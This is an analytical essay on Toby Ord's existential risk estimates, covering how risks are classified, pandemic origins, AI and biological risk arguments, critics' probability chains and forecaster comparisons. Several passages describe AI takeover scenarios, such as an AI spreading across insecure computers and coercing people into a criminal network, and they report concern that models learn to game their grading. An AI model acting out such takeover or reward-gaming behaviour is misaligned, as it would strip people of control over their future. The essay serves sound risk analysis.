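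Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take a different approach. Their bounds do not cover natural hazards that modern conditions have made worse, but they can still show how much of the danger must be new. Suppose someone claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. The survival record limits the natural part of that risk to 1 in 14,000 a year on their most cautious bound, or 1 in 870,000 on their most optimistic one. Modern conditions must then have multiplied the risk by at least

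(1/1,000) / (1/14,000) = 14, or (1/1,000) / (1/870,000) = 870.

Even with the smaller factor, about 93% of the risk would come from modern conditions. In general, if the risk from a natural hazard is more than twice the bound, most of that risk is man-made.

This protects Ord's claim that purely natural extinction risk is low, but it does not show that a factor of 14 or 870 is implausible. Solar storms did close to zero harm to early humans, so almost any danger from them today is many times greater. The calculation also partly supports Baum, since it implies that a high risk from a "natural" disease would be mostly man-made.

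The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. By Ord's rule, a solar storm that destroys power networks is not a natural risk, because the danger has grown. A rare "superflare" that damaged the ozone layer and caused a mass extinction would be a natural risk, if the Sun can produce one. The rule works well for deciding which routes to catastrophe the survival record covers, but badly for sorting whole hazards, because solar storms, asteroids and volcanoes can each cause catastrophe by some routes that count as natural and others that don't. Ord used this rule to move pandemics out of the natural chapter, and he could have done the same with parts of the other hazards.

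### The problem with "future"

The natural and anthropogenic chapters divide risks mainly by cause, while the future chapter divides them by date. A risk can therefore fit two chapters. Unaligned AI, for example, is man-made and was still a future risk in 2020. Ord's table lists AI under anthropogenic risks, which avoids the problem.

The label "future" also becomes outdated as technology develops. AI is now in wide everyday use, so the label no longer describes the technology. It may still describe the danger, since Ord was mainly concerned with systems more intelligent than humans that could take control of humanity's future. But the book gives no rule for when a risk should move from the chapter on future risks to the one on anthropogenic risks.

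Biological weapons are an awkward case for the same reason. Japan used plague against China during the Second World War, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, yet nuclear war is in the chapter on existing risks and engineered pandemics are in the one on future risks. Ord could answer that biotechnology will make far worse pathogens possible. That is a good reason to worry more about the future of biology, but the division would then depend on how much a risk is expected to grow. Naturally arising pandemics fit even less well among the future risks, because they are older than civilisation.

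Other researchers have found more consistent ways to divide the same risks. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) first groups risks by how they have changed over time. Some, such as large asteroid impacts, have been present since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Others, including natural pandemics and ecosystem collapse, have become more likely as the population and its demand for resources have grown. The rest came with new technology. Natural pandemics are therefore grouped with old risks that have grown, which is where Ord's reasoning suggests they belong. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review separates threats that are broadly unrelated to human activity from those that people cause or influence, with no separate category for future risks. AI, nuclear war, and natural and engineered pandemics fall in the human group.

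Ord's chapters are still useful as a rough guide to the evidence. For most natural risks, geologists and astronomers can count past events. For the existing man-made risks, researchers can inspect arsenals and measure temperatures, although neither nuclear weapons nor warming has yet caused an existential catastrophe. For most of the risks in the future chapter, they have to reason about technology that does not yet exist, so readers have good reason to ask how Ord arrived at his estimates there.

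### Sorting one pandemic in five ways

Classifications can also be designed to help people prevent disasters or limit the damage. Bostrom and Ćirković's edited collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) groups risks by whether they come from nature, unintended consequences or hostile acts. This divides man-made risks by intention, so a laboratory accident and an attack with the same virus fall into different categories.

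Avin and colleagues put less weight on the original cause and classify a disaster by which critical systems it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and which failures of prevention or mitigation allowed it. An asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation, so a way to produce food with little sunlight would help with all three. Ord's chapters separate nuclear war from the other two, which makes this shared solution harder to notice.

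Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object that researchers often picture an existential risk as a single event with a direct path to disaster. They argue that preventing hazards is only part of the problem, and researchers should also study the vulnerabilities and exposures within human systems. Their view is close to Baum's, but they present it as a general approach to existential risk, not mainly as a criticism of the word "natural".

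Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), classify each risk three times, once for each stage at which people might stop it:

- **Origin** is how the disaster starts. It may be natural, or people may cause it by accident, on purpose or without realising the danger.
- **Scaling** is how it becomes global. It may be large from the beginning, grow in a few big jumps, or "cascade" through many smaller steps.
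- **Endgame** is how it reaches the last survivors.

They give the example of terrorists who release an engineered virus that eventually kills everyone. This risk is malicious in its origin, cascading in its scaling, and a "vector" risk in its endgame.

To compare the schemes, suppose a new virus spreads around the world and kills nearly everyone. In one version, researchers had made it more infectious and it escaped from their laboratory by accident. In the other, it evolved on a farm and jumped from an animal to a worker. The table applies each scheme to both versions.

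| Scheme | Escape from a laboratory | Jump from a farm animal |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Engineered pandemic, in the future chapter | "Natural" pandemic, also in the future chapter |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Unintended consequence | Nature, or an unintended consequence of farming |
| Avin and colleagues | Harms human bodies; spreads by infection and travel; laboratory safety failed | Same harm and spread; veterinary surveillance failed |
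| Liu and colleagues | Vulnerable and exposed societies | The same |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Accident, cascading, vector | Natural, cascading, vector |

Once the virus is spreading, its origin makes little difference to who is in danger or how to protect them, but it matters a great deal for prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that natural and engineered pandemics may need different policies even if they harm the same systems and spread in the same way. Stricter laboratory rules could help prevent a laboratory accident, for example, but an outbreak that starts on a farm would call for better veterinary surveillance. This is the best reason to keep some classification by cause, and Baum's proposal to drop the distinction does not fully answer it.

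But the cause may be unknown even after a pandemic. Baum cites an estimate that Covid-19 had killed about 12.7 million people by January 2022, and researchers have studied it intensively. Yet *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (2025) describes its origin as widely disputed. The article also criticises a 2022 comment in *Nature* for relying on the claim that natural spillover probably started every viral pandemic since the start of the twentieth century.

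If Covid-19 came directly from an animal, it belongs with Ord's "natural" pandemics. If it escaped after researchers had altered it, it belongs with the engineered ones, which he considers more than 300 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. A third possibility is that researchers collected the virus from the wild and accidentally released it unaltered. Neither of Ord's entries clearly covers that case, because people would have caused an outbreak of a natural virus.

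The uncertainty also affects estimates of natural pandemic risk based on history, since researchers have to decide which past outbreaks to count. It may matter less for policy. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend dividing money between preventing disasters, responding to them early and making sure that some people survive the worst ones. Only prevention depends much on knowing where the next virus will come from, and a government can pay for both safer laboratories and better surveillance of farms without settling how COVID-19 began.

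## How well supported are the estimates for man-made and future risks?

Humanity's survival record is little help in estimating man-made risks, so Ord needs separate arguments for each. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he reaches each of his figures for AI and nuclear war by multiplying two probabilities. He gave reasons for his engineered pandemic estimate, but no calculation.

### Unaligned AI

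Ord thinks there is about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within 100 years. If they do, he thinks there is a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%, or 1 in 10.

The 50% comes partly from surveys, where AI experts and the public typically give about even odds for this century. *The Precipice* cites one where researchers, on average, gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Other participants answered a question about occupations instead of tasks, and their date was 2138. The change in wording moved the date by 77 years, which suggests that the researchers had no settled view. Still, 50% was a reasonable reading, because one date falls before the end of Ord's century and the other after it.

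The 20% estimate is harder to support. Ord argues that humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because they are better at reasoning, communicating and working together. Something that surpassed humans at all of these could take their place. He then asks why anyone would be much more than 80% confident of keeping control, when the researchers trying to align AI with human values find the problem extremely difficult and are not very hopeful.

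An AI could gain power without robots. Ord imagines one spreading to millions of poorly secured computers and paying, threatening or enticing people to act for it, until it ran a criminal underworld as powerful as a state. He does not claim that it would kill everyone. It might keep humans alive because they were interesting, but he would still call that an existential catastrophe, since people would no longer decide their own future.

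Ord argues that a 20% chance of ruin might not stop people from switching something on. He notes that states built nuclear arsenals despite the danger, and that some strategists counted mutual destruction as an advantage. Developers will also disagree about the odds, and those who go ahead will tend to be the ones who think the risk is small.

### Engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks

Ord rates engineered pandemics so far above natural ones mainly because somebody may be trying to cause a catastrophe. Natural selection favours diseases that spread, and killing the host is at most a side effect. He thinks research accidents contribute little risk, because the altered diseases are not very different from wild ones. He guesses that small groups that want to kill everyone contribute more over the century than weapons made by states, even though the groups have far fewer resources, because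 biotechnology is becoming available to many more people.

None of this explains why Ord's estimate is 1 in 30 and not 1 in 300. Part of the problem is that Ord, by his own account, held back "quite a lot" when writing about the worst possibilities, because describing them could help someone carry them out. He also said that people shouldn't simply trust anyone who claims to have heard frightening things. So he may have a stronger case for his figure than he has made public, but outsiders have no good way to judge it.

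Ord bases his other 1 in 30, for unforeseen risks, on the history of prediction. People 50 or 100 years ago would have struggled to predict the main dangers that worry him today, so he thinks it would be odd to assume that today's list is nearly complete. When asked why the figure was not higher, he admitted that he had less of a defence.

### Why nuclear war and climate change get only 1 in 1,000

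Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%. Together these give a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is lower than he expected when he started his research. The main danger is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities darkens and cools the Earth. Ord found that the scientists now working on nuclear winter don't think it could cause extinction, though Carl Sagan did. Places like New Zealand could keep fishing and would probably keep an industrial society going.

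Most of the remaining 2% is for things nobody has modelled. Scientists didn't propose nuclear winter until nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years, and they may have missed something else. A future arms race could also produce ten or a hundred times as many weapons.

His figure for climate change has a similar basis. Even in models of up to about 20°C of warming, he found substantial habitable areas, including coasts and high plateaus. He knows of no mechanism that would plausibly cause extinction or a permanent collapse. But the change might be faster than any in the Earth's history, and he does not want to rely on scientists having thought of every way it could go wrong.

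These figures leave out how each problem worsens other dangers. To include those indirect effects, Ord also estimates how much total existential risk would fall if a problem disappeared. He thinks removing the threat of war between great powers would cut the total by about a tenth, or 1 in 60 in absolute terms. That is nearly 17 times his figure for nuclear war, since rivalry makes countries build more weapons and cooperate less. For climate change, he gives a very rough range of 0.1% to 1%.

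### Longer chains and smaller numbers

One critic, writing in 2020, replaced Ord's two steps for AI with four. People must build AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything, it must gain enough power to dominate them, it must have a reason to do so, and it must then either kill everyone or stay in control permanently. The critic's figures were

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000. The first step is the same as Ord's. The disagreement is over what happens next, where Ord has 20% and the critic has 0.1%.

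The critic doubts that intelligence brings power. Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their time, and they rose by taking over existing organisations through loyalty and fear, which might be hard for a machine to inspire. Ord also assumes that the AI would try to get as much reward as possible, whereas people often settle for what is good enough. An AI's goals might also change over time, so its rule might not last.

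An AI safety researcher replied with an estimate of about 8%. It combines an 80% chance of building such AI, a 10% chance that many systems together have both the motive and the ability to take power, and a 99% chance that they keep it. The researcher saw no reason why an AI couldn't build relationships through a screen, as people do. The reply is most convincing on the last step, because a system that had already subjugated humanity would have little reason to give up power. Changing only that step in the critic's chain raises the result to about 1 in 200. The rest of the gap comes mostly from different estimates of AI's ability to take power. Both give a 10% chance that AI would have the motive, but the researcher thinks many systems working together would have about a 95% chance of succeeding, while the critic gives a single system a 10% chance.

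For engineered pandemics the critic used five steps: a disease capable of causing extinction is possible, people become able to make it this century, someone makes and releases it, public health measures fail everywhere, and medicine fails too. The result is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002,

or 1 in 500,000, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's figure. Some of that difference comes from the question, since the critic counts only extinction and Ord also counts permanent collapse. Long chains are also very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Tripling every step would multiply the answer by 243, to about 1 in 2,000. Even then it would be about 70 times lower than Ord's.

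The critic warned readers not to take these numbers very seriously. Their advantage over Ord's 1 in 30 is that readers can see which step to dispute.

### Who has to prove what

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, found no argument in the biological part of Ord's book that would justify his estimate of 1 in 30. Ord describes laboratory accidents, but a thousand-page report for the US government on the riskiest kind of research modelled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk. Ord describes the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but leaves out an expert's judgement that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. He also says that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out deadly chemical attacks, wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad disputes this, and adds that a group's wish to destroy humanity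 would not show that biotechnology will make it possible.

He thinks most experts doubt that such high risks exist, so anyone who disagrees needs especially strong evidence. In his series, he makes a similar complaint about estimates of climate risk.

A commenter on Thorstad's essay replied that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and that nobody could have evidence of this yet. A weapons programme that used the science of the 1980s can't provide that evidence either. Another commenter pointed out that vaccines and protective equipment will also improve, so better technology does not necessarily mean more risk.

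The underlying disagreement is about what probability to start from. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that starting near zero and demanding proof may be a useful rule for science, where it guards against false discoveries, but is a poor way to decide what to believe. If people built something more intelligent than themselves, he would start by putting the chance of losing control anywhere between 5% and 95%. His interviewers objected that this reasoning could justify worrying about anything poorly understood. Ord agreed that uncertainty alone isn't enough, and said he would be far less concerned without the specific arguments about intelligence and power.

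That defence works better for AI than for biology. Nobody has ever built something more intelligent than humanity, so there is no record to start from. People have been able to make biological weapons for a long time, and the small number of deaths so far is some evidence about how often anyone is both willing and able to use them. Thorstad has shown that the book does not establish its estimate of 1 in 30, but he has not shown that the true figure is tiny, because his strongest evidence is about past technology.

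### What the figures include

Readers have also questioned Ord's claim that each estimate could easily be off by a factor of 3. An error of ten or a hundred times seems possible for risks that depend so heavily on judgement. For AI, a hundredfold error could only be an overestimate, since Ord's figure is already 10%. Ord himself was less strict in the interview, where he said that 2% for AI was "not all that different" from his own 10%, and that it would not take much evidence to move someone by a factor of 5.

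It is also unclear which dangers Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI covers. *The Precipice* concentrates on an AI that seizes control, but it also mentions that people might gradually hand over decisions to AI, or that someone might deliberately misuse a very powerful system. If the estimate leaves these two dangers out, Ord's table has no obvious place for them and his total for AI should be higher.

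Ord's estimate of 1 in 50 for "other" man-made risks is also surprisingly high. It covers five kinds of danger, from dystopias to hostile aliens, so at least one must have a risk of about 0.4% or more. That is four times his estimate for nuclear war, and he does not say which danger it is.

### Would there have been smaller disasters first?

If engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies each had a 3% chance of ending humanity's future, one might expect smaller disasters, such as ones that killed a tenth of humanity, to be much more common. Wars and natural pandemics follow this pattern, with many small ones for every large one. Nobody has seen this pattern in engineered diseases.

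The simplest reply is that most of the danger comes from technology that doesn't exist yet, so it can't have caused disasters of any size. Ord similarly argues that the lack of past attacks shows that few of the people who could cause a catastrophe wanted to, but is very weak evidence about a world in which a hundred or a thousand times as many people could.

Some risks may not produce smaller disasters first. An AI with the means and motive to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone, and a physics experiment that destroyed the planet would not cause a lesser disaster beforehand. This is much less plausible for pandemics, since most failed attempts to cause a global one would still do visible harm. The absence of smaller disasters is therefore weak evidence against Ord's figures today. It would become stronger evidence about pandemics if biotechnology spread for decades without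 such a disaster.

### What other forecasters think

At a 2008 conference in Oxford, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord later worked on the book, informally surveyed the participants about human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of forecasting short-term questions) spent months trying to persuade each other. The table gives the median answers beside Ord's estimates.

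| Forecasters | Outcome and deadline | All causes | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 19% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 17% | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

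Ord's figures can be expected to be higher than the others because they cover about 20 more years and include collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. Including these outcomes could matter a great deal for AI, since he does not expect every AI catastrophe to involve extinction. His estimate for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters', but his estimates are about 26 times higher for AI and more than 300 times higher for engineered pandemics, the risks with the least evidence.

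The similarity between Ord's total and the result from the 2008 conference is weaker support than it looks. The people at the conference were already interested in catastrophes, and many researchers in this small field knew each other's work. Later forecasters could also have read Ord's table before choosing their own numbers, and people who start from the same figure and adjust it a little will agree even if the figure is wrong.

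By 2025, specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall on the tournament's early questions, so the results have not shown which group to trust. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust their expectations of slow progress, though a forecaster could be wrong about the speed of AI and right about its danger. In a 2025 review of extinction risks, ÓhÉigeartaigh also treats expert estimates with caution, because extinction would require events that are either historically very rare or entirely new.

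### What has changed since the book

Ord chose 1 in 6 over his business-as-usual figure of 1 in 3 because he expected people to respond to the dangers. Covid-19 was an early test of that assumption. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that biosecurity experts had expected panic followed by neglect, but even the panic never came. He found spending on future pandemics disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Governments had responded more strongly to AI, with 28 countries and the European Union signing a declaration at a British summit in 2023. But the largest technology companies had begun racing each other, which he thought would encourage them to take more risks.

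Some of the changes he described affect the basis for his original estimates. Much of the climate risk came from the chance that the planet would warm far more than expected. When he wrote the book, scientists thought there was about a 1 in 6 chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause more than 4.5°C of warming. They now think there is a 95% chance that it would cause less than 5°C. According to *Climate Change and Longtermism*, a book-length report, the chance of 6°C of warming under current policies has fallen from over 10% to well below 1%. Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war depended partly on the size of existing arsenals, which he now thought would probably grow.

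Some of the news about pandemics was good. Several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year, although experts had expected them to take at least two, and cleaner indoor air could slow the spread of many diseases at once. But AI could give more people the knowledge to cause harm.

Ord's account of AI has aged the most. In 2024 he said that language models were "not (inherently) agents", so the scenario in his book did not directly apply to them. He also thought their abilities might plateau near human level, because they learned from human writing. But he allowed that people would probably turn them into agents, and that a new approach might take them further. Both have happened. By late 2026 models routinely worked as agents, and they had solved famous open problems in mathematics that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve.

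This makes Ord's 50% for the first step look too low. If it were 90% and the chance of losing control, the second step, stayed at 20%, his estimate for AI would rise from 10% to 18%. Keeping the estimate at 10% would require lowering the chance of losing control to about 11%. There is some reason to lower it, since models trained on human writing have learned a great deal about human values and, as Ord put it, the problem is now to make them care.

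Some experts would raise it instead. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. They argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects depend on how quickly people adopt it and how much power they give it. On their view, the chance of losing control to very capable AI could be small even if such AI is almost certain to arrive.
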